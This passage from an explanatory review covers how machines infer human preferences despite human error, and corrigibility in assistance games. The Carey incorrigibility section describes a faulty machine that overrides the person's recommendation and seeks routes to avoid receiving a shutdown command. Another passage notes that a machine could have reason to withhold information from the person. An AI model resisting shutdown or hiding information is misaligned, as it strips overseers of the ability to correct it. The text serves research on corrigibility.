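Vanishing regret is not enough to recover the full reward function. Suppose there are two genres and the viewer always picks thrillers. Thrillers may be worth 1 and comedies 0, or both may be worth ½. The viewer has no regret in either case and behaves identically. The distance between these reward functions, as the points (1, 0) and (½, ½), is 0.71. Any estimate will therefore be off by at least 0.35 per round on average for one of them. More observations don't help, because the viewer never picks a comedy.

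The alternative is to assume that the viewer chooses by the noisily rational rule, using their own estimate of each genre's reward, and that this estimate converges to the truth. The viewer then keeps choosing every genre occasionally, and the frequencies reveal how much they like each one. If p_t(a) is the share of choices that went to option a before round t, there are m options, and their rewards add up to a known total σ, the machine estimates

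$$R_t(a) = \beta\left(\log p_t(a) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a'} \log p_t(a')\right) + \frac{\sigma}{m}$$

For example, suppose a viewer with β = 1 has chosen thrillers 60 times, comedies 30 times and westerns 10 times. If the rewards add up to 0, the estimates are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. A single answer requires a known total, because adding the same amount to every reward would leave the choices unchanged. The machine also needs the value of β, because doubling it doubles every gap between the estimates.

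The machine's error comes partly from the limited number of choices it has seen and partly from the viewer's own mistaken estimates. If the viewer's total error grows like √T, the machine's does too, apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving the average error takes roughly four times as many choices. The guarantee applies only once the viewer has tried every option, and it is weak when they rarely choose one of them. A more rational viewer is harder to learn from in this respect, because they choose the options they like less even more rarely. With β = 0.2 and the same tastes, the viewer would pick a western about once in 8,000 choices.

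With several states, the same method recovers the long-run values of actions, not their immediate rewards. It also has to assume that the values in each state add up to a known total. Like an anchor action, this assumption fixes the level of the values, which can't be inferred from the choices.

The results for one state and for several follow the same pattern:

| Assumption about the person | Best action | Noisily rational choice probabilities | Full rewards, or action values with several states |
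|---|---|---|---|
| Average regret vanishes | Proved possible | Proved impossible | Proved impossible |
| Choices become noisily rational | Conjectured | Conjectured | Proved possible, with a normalisation |

With a single state, the machine can recover the full rewards, and this proved result gives some guarantee about finding the best action. If each estimated reward is wrong by at most e, choosing the action with the highest estimate loses at most 2e. The conjecture is the stronger claim that the total loss grows no faster than √T, and that this bound does not worsen when the person rarely chooses some options.

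### A test with language models

To find out whether a machine can separate preferences from mistakes in practice, researchers need to know the preferences beforehand. Nobody can assign preferences to a person, but *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, tries to do so with three language models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The researchers wrote instructions in ordinary language for 23 personas, each with intended weights in the utility function

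$$U = w_m\left[(1-\alpha)X + \alpha Y\right] - w_q\,|X-Y| + w_e E, \qquad w_m + |w_q| + w_e = 1$$

X is the model's own payoff, Y is its partner's, and E is an environmental outcome. A persona with w_e = 1 cares only about the environment. α is the share of a persona's concern for money that goes to the partner. Making the weights add up to 1 fixes the scale of utility, which we can't estimate separately from β using choices alone.

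The models then played three games in which they chose a number of tokens from 0 to 10 each round. In the public goods game, contributing lowers the player's own earnings but raises the pair's total. In the collective-risk game, the players risk a loss if their combined contribution is too small. In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared resource that can collapse. The researchers inferred the weights together with five features of the decision process: the noise level, the discounting of future rounds, the chance of looking only one round ahead, the tendency to repeat the last action, and the chance of choosing entirely at random.

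A small contribution could mean that the model puts little weight on its partner's payoff, or that it failed to look ahead. The design supplies extra information to separate these explanations. Each game had 500 scenarios with different incentives, and the models played 100 of them ten times each, which helps to measure noise. The prompt disclosed the fixed rule that the partner followed, so the researchers didn't have to infer what the model expected its partner to do. They also chose priors that favoured accurate, far-sighted choice, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

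For comparison, the models also completed 15 sets of one-off choices, mostly standard tests of social and environmental preferences. The inferred weights broadly matched the intended ones, with one large exception:

| Setting | Correlation between intended and inferred preferences | Inferred environmental weight when the intended weight was 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Collective-risk game | 0.92 | 0.985 |
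| Public goods game | 0.89 | 0.879 |
| Common-pool game | 0.87 | 0.423 |
| One-off choices | 0.83 | 0.945 |

The method distinguished extreme personas much better than moderate ones. Across the games, intended weights of 1/3 and 1/2 on money produced average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48.

The researchers also tested predictions on scenarios they had not used for fitting. Inferring the preferences predicted choices better than fixing them at their intended values, even when the other five features could adjust. Leaving out those features and assuming nearly perfect choice made predictions worse on most measures. Both parts of the explanation therefore help predict behaviour, but this doesn't prove that the method has divided the behaviour between them correctly. The researchers acknowledge that fitting both together does not establish a unique way to separate them.

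The instructions are also an imperfect guide to a model's actual preferences, because the model may not adopt the ones it is given. The environmental personas that scored 0.423 in the common-pool game may have put less weight on the environment than instructed, or they may have misjudged how to protect it. The prompt gave the rule linking choices to environmental changes, but the models had to work out the consequences themselves. A follow-up experiment could state the environmental result of every option before the model chooses. If the choices became greener, miscalculation would be the more likely explanation.

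## What the machine assumes about the person, and what wrong assumptions cost

Behaviour alone can't separate preferences from mistakes, so every model of imperfect choice has to bring in some assumptions from outside. The models in the earlier sections bring in different ones:

| Model of the person | Probabilities of different preferences | Noise level | Form of the errors | Does the person know what the action is worth? | Do both want the same thing? | What the person believes about the machine |
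|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy chooser | Known | Known | Costly errors are rarer | Yes | Yes | Doesn't matter |
| Random preferences | Known | Known, as p₊ and p₋ | Any, between two options | Yes | Not if the person is anti-rational | Doesn't matter |
| Sender of messages | Known to both | Known, or zero | Noisily rational, or none | Yes | Yes | They know how it learns |
| Player with other goals | Known, or goals given | Known, or zero | Noisily rational, or none | Usually | No | They expect a certain equilibrium or role |
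| Wrong beliefs or limited thinking | Known, or goals given | Known or inferred | On the designer's list | Not always | Yes | Usually left out |
| Learned from data | Some goals known, or people near-optimal | Learned | Learned | Not required | Yes, if the machine assists | Whatever the data reflect |

"Known" means that a designer writes the value into the machine, and the model's results hold only if that value is right.

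### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption. In their file-deletion game, only the person knows which version of the operating system they have, and only the machine can see which version its code was written for.

Asking every time is still worth 1 on average, as it was when the machine couldn't see its code. The machine does better if it runs code for the old version without asking, which earns 3 on the old system and loses 1 on the new one. It should ask only about code for the new version, which earns 5 on the new system and 0 on the old one, where the person refuses it. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the most the machine and the person can achieve together. So a machine that shares a perfectly rational person's goals may still do best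 by sometimes acting without asking.

If the machine could tell the person which code it had, it could always defer, and the person would allow exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows.

It would be natural to expect a better-informed person to be asked more often, but the opposite can happen. In another version of the game, there are three systems and two kinds of code, and all six combinations are equally likely:

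| Person's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of their version number, they refuse whenever it is 1. The machine does best to ask every time, for an average payoff of 1. If the person can see the whole number, the machine does best to run code A without asking and to ask only about code B, which the person refuses if they have version 1.0. This policy avoids only the −5 payoff and averages 1.33, compared with 1.17 for asking every time.

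Letting the machine send a message can also make it defer less. Suppose the machine sees X, Y or Z and the person sees one of four things, with all twelve combinations equally likely. The payoffs are a rescaled version of Garber and colleagues' example, with one change:

| Person sees | Machine sees X | Machine sees Y | Machine sees Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
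| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The average payoff depends on how many different signals the machine can send when it asks:

| Signals | Always ask | Ask about X and Y, act alone on Z |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 2.46 |
| Two | 3.25 | 3.29 |
| Three | 3.46 | 3.29 |

With two signals, the machine can distinguish X from Y for the person, but it has no signal left for Z. It therefore handles Z alone, although it would have asked about Z if it couldn't send signals at all. (In the original example, the 1.5 is a 1 and the two plans tie when there are two signals, so the example doesn't quite prove the claim. Raising that payoff to 1.5 fixes it.)

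Some of these results depend on the person drawing conclusions from the machine's decision to ask. But Garber and colleagues find that more information can reduce deferring even if the person draws no such conclusions. With such a person, more information can also lower the payoff for both, which could give a machine a reason to withhold information from the person.

If the payoff includes everything the person cares about, they should be glad that the machine sometimes acts alone. The danger is that the payoff leaves something out. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee that a machine in an assistance game shuts down when it should. Two of these are that the machine knows what the person has observed and that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. Either condition could easily fail when the machine works with busy or distracted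 people.

### An error in the reward function

Uncertainty makes a machine defer to a person only if the machine is uncertain about the thing its designer got wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only the person knows θ, and they recommend a plan. One machine in ten has a sign error and values the risky plan at 2 + 52θ.

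A faulty machine values the risky plan at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky plan whatever the person recommends. The person loses 50 when θ = 1, which happens 5 per cent of the time, so these losses average 2.5 per game. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the game is worth about −1.05 to the person.

Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty machine, though uncertain about θ, prefers to carry on whatever the value of θ. If the designer instead forces every machine to obey a shutdown command, the person can recommend the safe plan and shut down any machine that starts the risky one. The game is then worth 0.9 to them. But the faulty machine still prefers to finish the risky plan, so it will take a route on which it never receives the command if it can find one.

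Carey also considers rewarding the machine for shutting down. If the reward is large, working machines shut down too. If it exactly matches what the machine would have received by carrying on, the machine accepts shutdown only when avoiding the command would leave it worse off. Even a tiny benefit from avoiding the command would lead it to avoid shutdown again.

Carey notes that a wrong prior can do the same damage as a wrong reward function. If the designer of the file-deleting machine from the off-switch game forgot that people might still need old files, the machine's prior would leave no chance that deleting them was bad, and it would treat every refusal as a mistake.

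*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving the machine separate rewards in strict order of priority, with those for safety, including shutdown, ranked above the task reward. An error in the task reward can then never outweigh a shutdown command. Benavoli and colleagues' strict priority for shutdown works the same way. Neither approach relies on the machine's uncertainty about what people want, but the designer still has to specify the safety rewards correctly.

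### Assuming too little noise

The noise level is easier to get wrong than the sign of a reward, since designers often just pick a value. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of the assumed value using simulated people who taught a machine about a grid of coloured squares. The people demonstrated routes, compared pairs of routes, or stopped the machine partway along a route. One machine always assumed β = 1. Another first estimated β by giving each person four known goals and observing five responses to each. Both then inferred an unknown goal from five responses.

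When people were much noisier than β = 1, the machine with the fixed value chose much worse plans than the one that had estimated β. When people were less noisy than that, the fixed value did little harm.

If the person at the fork in the corridor never makes mistakes, they always step towards their real goal, so a machine that assumes too high a β only takes longer to become confident. But if the person wants the study and steps left by mistake, a machine that assumes too low a β becomes confident of the wrong goal. At β = 0.5, that one step lowers the probability that the study is the goal from 50 per cent to less than 2 per cent.

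Ghosal and colleagues also tested people whose mistakes were partly systematic. Estimating β helped with people who cared too little about the future and with people who focused on the most intense moments of a route, although a machine that knew the true bias often did much better. It didn't help with optimists and pessimists, who misjudged the chances of good outcomes. The β that best fitted their behaviour varied more between goals, so an estimate based on some goals was a poor guide to others.

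Seven people then took part in a user study. The controls sometimes slipped, which made it harder to demonstrate a route than to compare two. For each of five goals, the machine estimated β from the person's responses to the other four. This improved what it learned from demonstrations but made little difference with comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the machine could choose which kind of response to request.

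This is encouraging, but the method depends on telling people what to want and trusting them to act as though they wanted it. That is easy with coloured squares but would be hard with something like a choice of career.

### Seeing lessons where there are none

A machine can also be wrong about whether a person is trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019) ask in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* whether it is worse for the machine to assume a person is teaching when they aren't, or to fail to recognize that they are.

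In one example, a person can reach their destination equally well by the pavement or across the grass, and the machine has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, an ordinary person takes each route half the time, while a teacher always crosses the grass to show the machine that it is allowed. Suppose the machine initially gives a 50 per cent probability that the grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. A literal machine, which assumes that the person is not teaching it, lowers that probability to one third. A pragmatic machine, which assumes that the person is a teacher, lowers it to zero.

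If the person is not teaching and the grass is allowed, the pragmatic machine is certain of the wrong answer half the time. The literal machine makes a milder mistake when a teacher takes the pavement. It is less sure than it could be that the grass is off limits.

Milli and Dragan prove that this ranking holds in any game where both players receive the same payoff. Write P₀ for an ordinary person, P₁ for a teacher, M₀ for a literal machine and M₁ for a pragmatic one. Then

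$$U(P_1, M_1) \ge U(P_1, M_0) \ge U(P_0, M_0) \ge U(P_0, M_1)$$

The outer two inequalities hold because each machine is the best response to the kind of person it expects. The middle one holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal machine as an ordinary person does. So treating a teacher as an ordinary person is never worse than the opposite mistake.

They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people crossed a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The others knew that a learner would study their route and that they would also receive the learner's points. The literal machine inferred the rewards more accurately from both groups, but the difference was not statistically significant for the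 people who were trying to teach.

The pragmatic machine should have done better with the second group, and it did in simulations where people taught exactly as the model predicted. But the model of an ordinary person better described 30 per cent of the real people who had a reason to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic machine's accuracy fell to 90 per cent but was still higher than the literal machine's. Real teachers must therefore also differ from the model in other ways, which the researchers could not identify.

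A more accurate model of the teachers didn't help the pragmatic machine either. One reason may be that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring goals. Milli and Dragan construct a small example with nine observations of people who have one of two goals. The better predictor makes the observed actions four times as likely as its rival does. But when it works backwards from the actions, it gives the nine correct goals a combined probability of only 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the rival. The better predictor owes its advantage to one action that only people with one of the goals ever take. That action reveals the goal under either model, so predicting its frequency more accurately doesn't help with inference. (The paper's printed figure for the rival works out at 0.099, which would reverse the conclusion, but this is a slip in an exponent.)

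### Which small errors are safe

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors in a human model would be harmless if the machine had unlimited data. If the machine assumes people choose perfectly, no error is safe. If it assumes noisy rationality, it will still find the person's best plan as long as, in every situation, the person sometimes takes each action and takes the best one most often. But it is guaranteed to rank all the other plans correctly only if its sole mistake is about the noise level.

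A wrong noise level is harmless here because it only rescales the rewards, without changing the ranking of plans. In contrast, Ghosal and colleagues' machines had only a few responses to learn from, so an overconfident one could settle on the wrong goal before the evidence corrected it.

Two other errors remain harmful however much data the machine has: a wrong belief about what the person's actions lead to, and a wrong discount factor. Suppose someone with a discount factor of ½ has no preference between a snack now and a dinner two steps later. The dinner must be worth four snacks to them, but a machine that assumes a factor of 0.9 will conclude that it is worth only 1.23. If the machine can give the person either two snacks or a dinner right now, it will choose the snacks. Skalse and Abate find this result surprising because discount factors are often chosen somewhat arbitrarily.

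Skalse and Abate's 2022 analysis counts a reward function as either right or wrong, so it can't show whether a small error in the human model causes only a small error in the reward. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measures the distance between two reward functions, ignoring differences that never affect how they rank plans. The distance is 0 when both rank all plans in the same order and 1 when the rewards are exact opposites. Skalse and Abate conclude that a very mild error in the human model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

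A small habit that the model leaves out can reverse the preference it infers. Suppose a person who slightly prefers tea to coffee would choose tea 50.5 per cent of the time, but a habit of reaching for the cup on the left lowers this to 49.5 per cent. A noisily rational model that leaves out the habit will infer that they prefer coffee, even though their behaviour has changed by only one percentage point.

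If the person barely cares what they drink, this error does little harm. But people who care a great deal can also choose almost at random when a question is hard, as many of the students in Nairobi did with a month's income at stake. Their preferences would affect their choices only slightly, and a small bias could easily hide that effect.

### Losing confidence when predictions fail

A machine can adjust the noise level it assumes while it watches the person, instead of fixing it beforehand. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses this to decide when a self-driving car's safety system should take over from its planner. The usual safety system works out every situation from which the other driver could force a crash, and intervenes before the car reaches one. This is safe but very cautious, because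 most drivers aren't trying to crash.

Tian and colleagues' system rules out human movements that are very unlikely under its model, a leader-follower game with a noisily rational driver. The system maintains a belief about whether the driver is leading or following and whether β is 0.05, 1 or 10, and updates it by Bayes' rule. If the driver keeps acting in ways that are unlikely under the game, the belief shifts towards β = 10. Almost any movement is then plausible under the model, so the system goes back to guarding against every movement.

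They simulated 20 merges at a roundabout with each of three kinds of driver. The table shows how often each safety system took control:

| Simulated driver | Guards against everything | Adjusts its confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plays the game rationally | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Plays the game with noise | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Distracted, doesn't react | 42.1 | 41.7 |

Neither the system that adjusted its confidence in the game model nor the one that guarded against everything had a collision. A version that always relied fully on the model crashed in 25 per cent of its encounters with the distracted driver. On recordings of 200 real encounters between cars, the adjusting system flagged fewer as unsafe than the one that guarded against everything, but it still flagged some ordinary human driving.

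The same remedy could backfire in the off-switch game. A higher β makes the car more careful because the car has to prepare for more possible movements. But it also makes a person's answer less informative, so a machine deciding whether to ask permission has less reason to ask. The file-deleting machine asked at β = 4 but deleted the files without asking at β = 20. If a machine like that raised β every time a person surprised it, repeated surprising refusals could lead it to stop asking.

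### Advice that people may not follow

*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) studies a machine that can only make suggestions. The machine has the best plan but no guarantee that the person will follow it. In the paper's example, going left at the start earns a safe 0.5. Going right leads to a second junction, where going right again earns 1 and going left loses 1. Without suggestions, the person goes left at the start, and would pick a direction at random if they ever reached the second junction.

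Suppose the person accepts each suggestion with probability α and otherwise does what they would have done alone. If the machine always suggests going right, the person reaches the second junction with probability α and earns α there on average. The total is

$$V = \frac{1-\alpha}{2} + \alpha^2$$

which is more than 0.5 only if α is above ½. A person who accepts a quarter of the suggestions earns 0.44, so they would have been better off without help. The machine has persuaded them to start a plan that they may not finish. It should suggest going left to someone like this and save the ambitious plan for people who usually take its advice.

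To find the right advice, Dieckow and Murena treat the chance that the person ignores a suggestion as part of the environment, then look for the best plan in that environment. If the machine's model of the person is correct, its advice can't leave the person worse off on average than no advice would.

The machine doesn't know α at first, so it learns from each response. If the person's own behaviour is π and the machine suggests â, it expects action a with probability

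$$P(a) = \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[a = \hat a] + (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a)$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the person does what the machine suggested and 0 otherwise. Suppose the machine thinks α is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. At the second junction it suggests going right, and the person goes left. This had a probability of 0.1 if α is 0.8 and 0.4 if α is 0.2, so the machine now gives the lower value a probability of 80 per cent.

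Dieckow and Murena tested the method with simulated people who crossed a grid and were drawn to some landmarks and repelled by others. When people accepted at most 30 per cent of suggestions, the machine that learned about them did significantly better than one that always suggested the best move, and as well as one that had that information from the start. In a separate test, performance fell most when the machine greatly overestimated how often people would accept its advice. When people became less willing to listen over time, the machine saved its suggestions for the moments that mattered most.

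The method has not been tried with real people. The machine is given the person's goal, which other machines have to work out. Because that goal is to reach the target, the machine treats the person's attraction to a landmark as an error. If a person made a detour because they enjoyed the view, the machine would advise them to stop.

### What the remedies still take for granted

Even when β is estimated instead of guessed, the machine still assumes that errors are noisily rational. Ghosal and colleagues' optimists show what can happen when they aren't. Models of forgetting or limited planning replace this assumption with a more specific one. Dieckow and Murena's method requires a formula for how often a person accepts advice and what they do otherwise, but not an explanation of why they refuse it. When the simulated person acted at random, Dieckow and Murena's machine did about as well as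 one that always suggested the best move, which suggests that the method can work with at least one wrong formula.

Tian and colleagues' safety system depends least on a theory of human error. When its model fails, it can fall back on the physical limits of a car, which can only turn and accelerate so fast. A machine that must infer preferences has no similar fallback, because nothing physical limits what a person might want. If it tried to guard against every possible reward function, every plan would risk at least half of the largest possible loss, according to a result that Armstrong and Mindermann cite.
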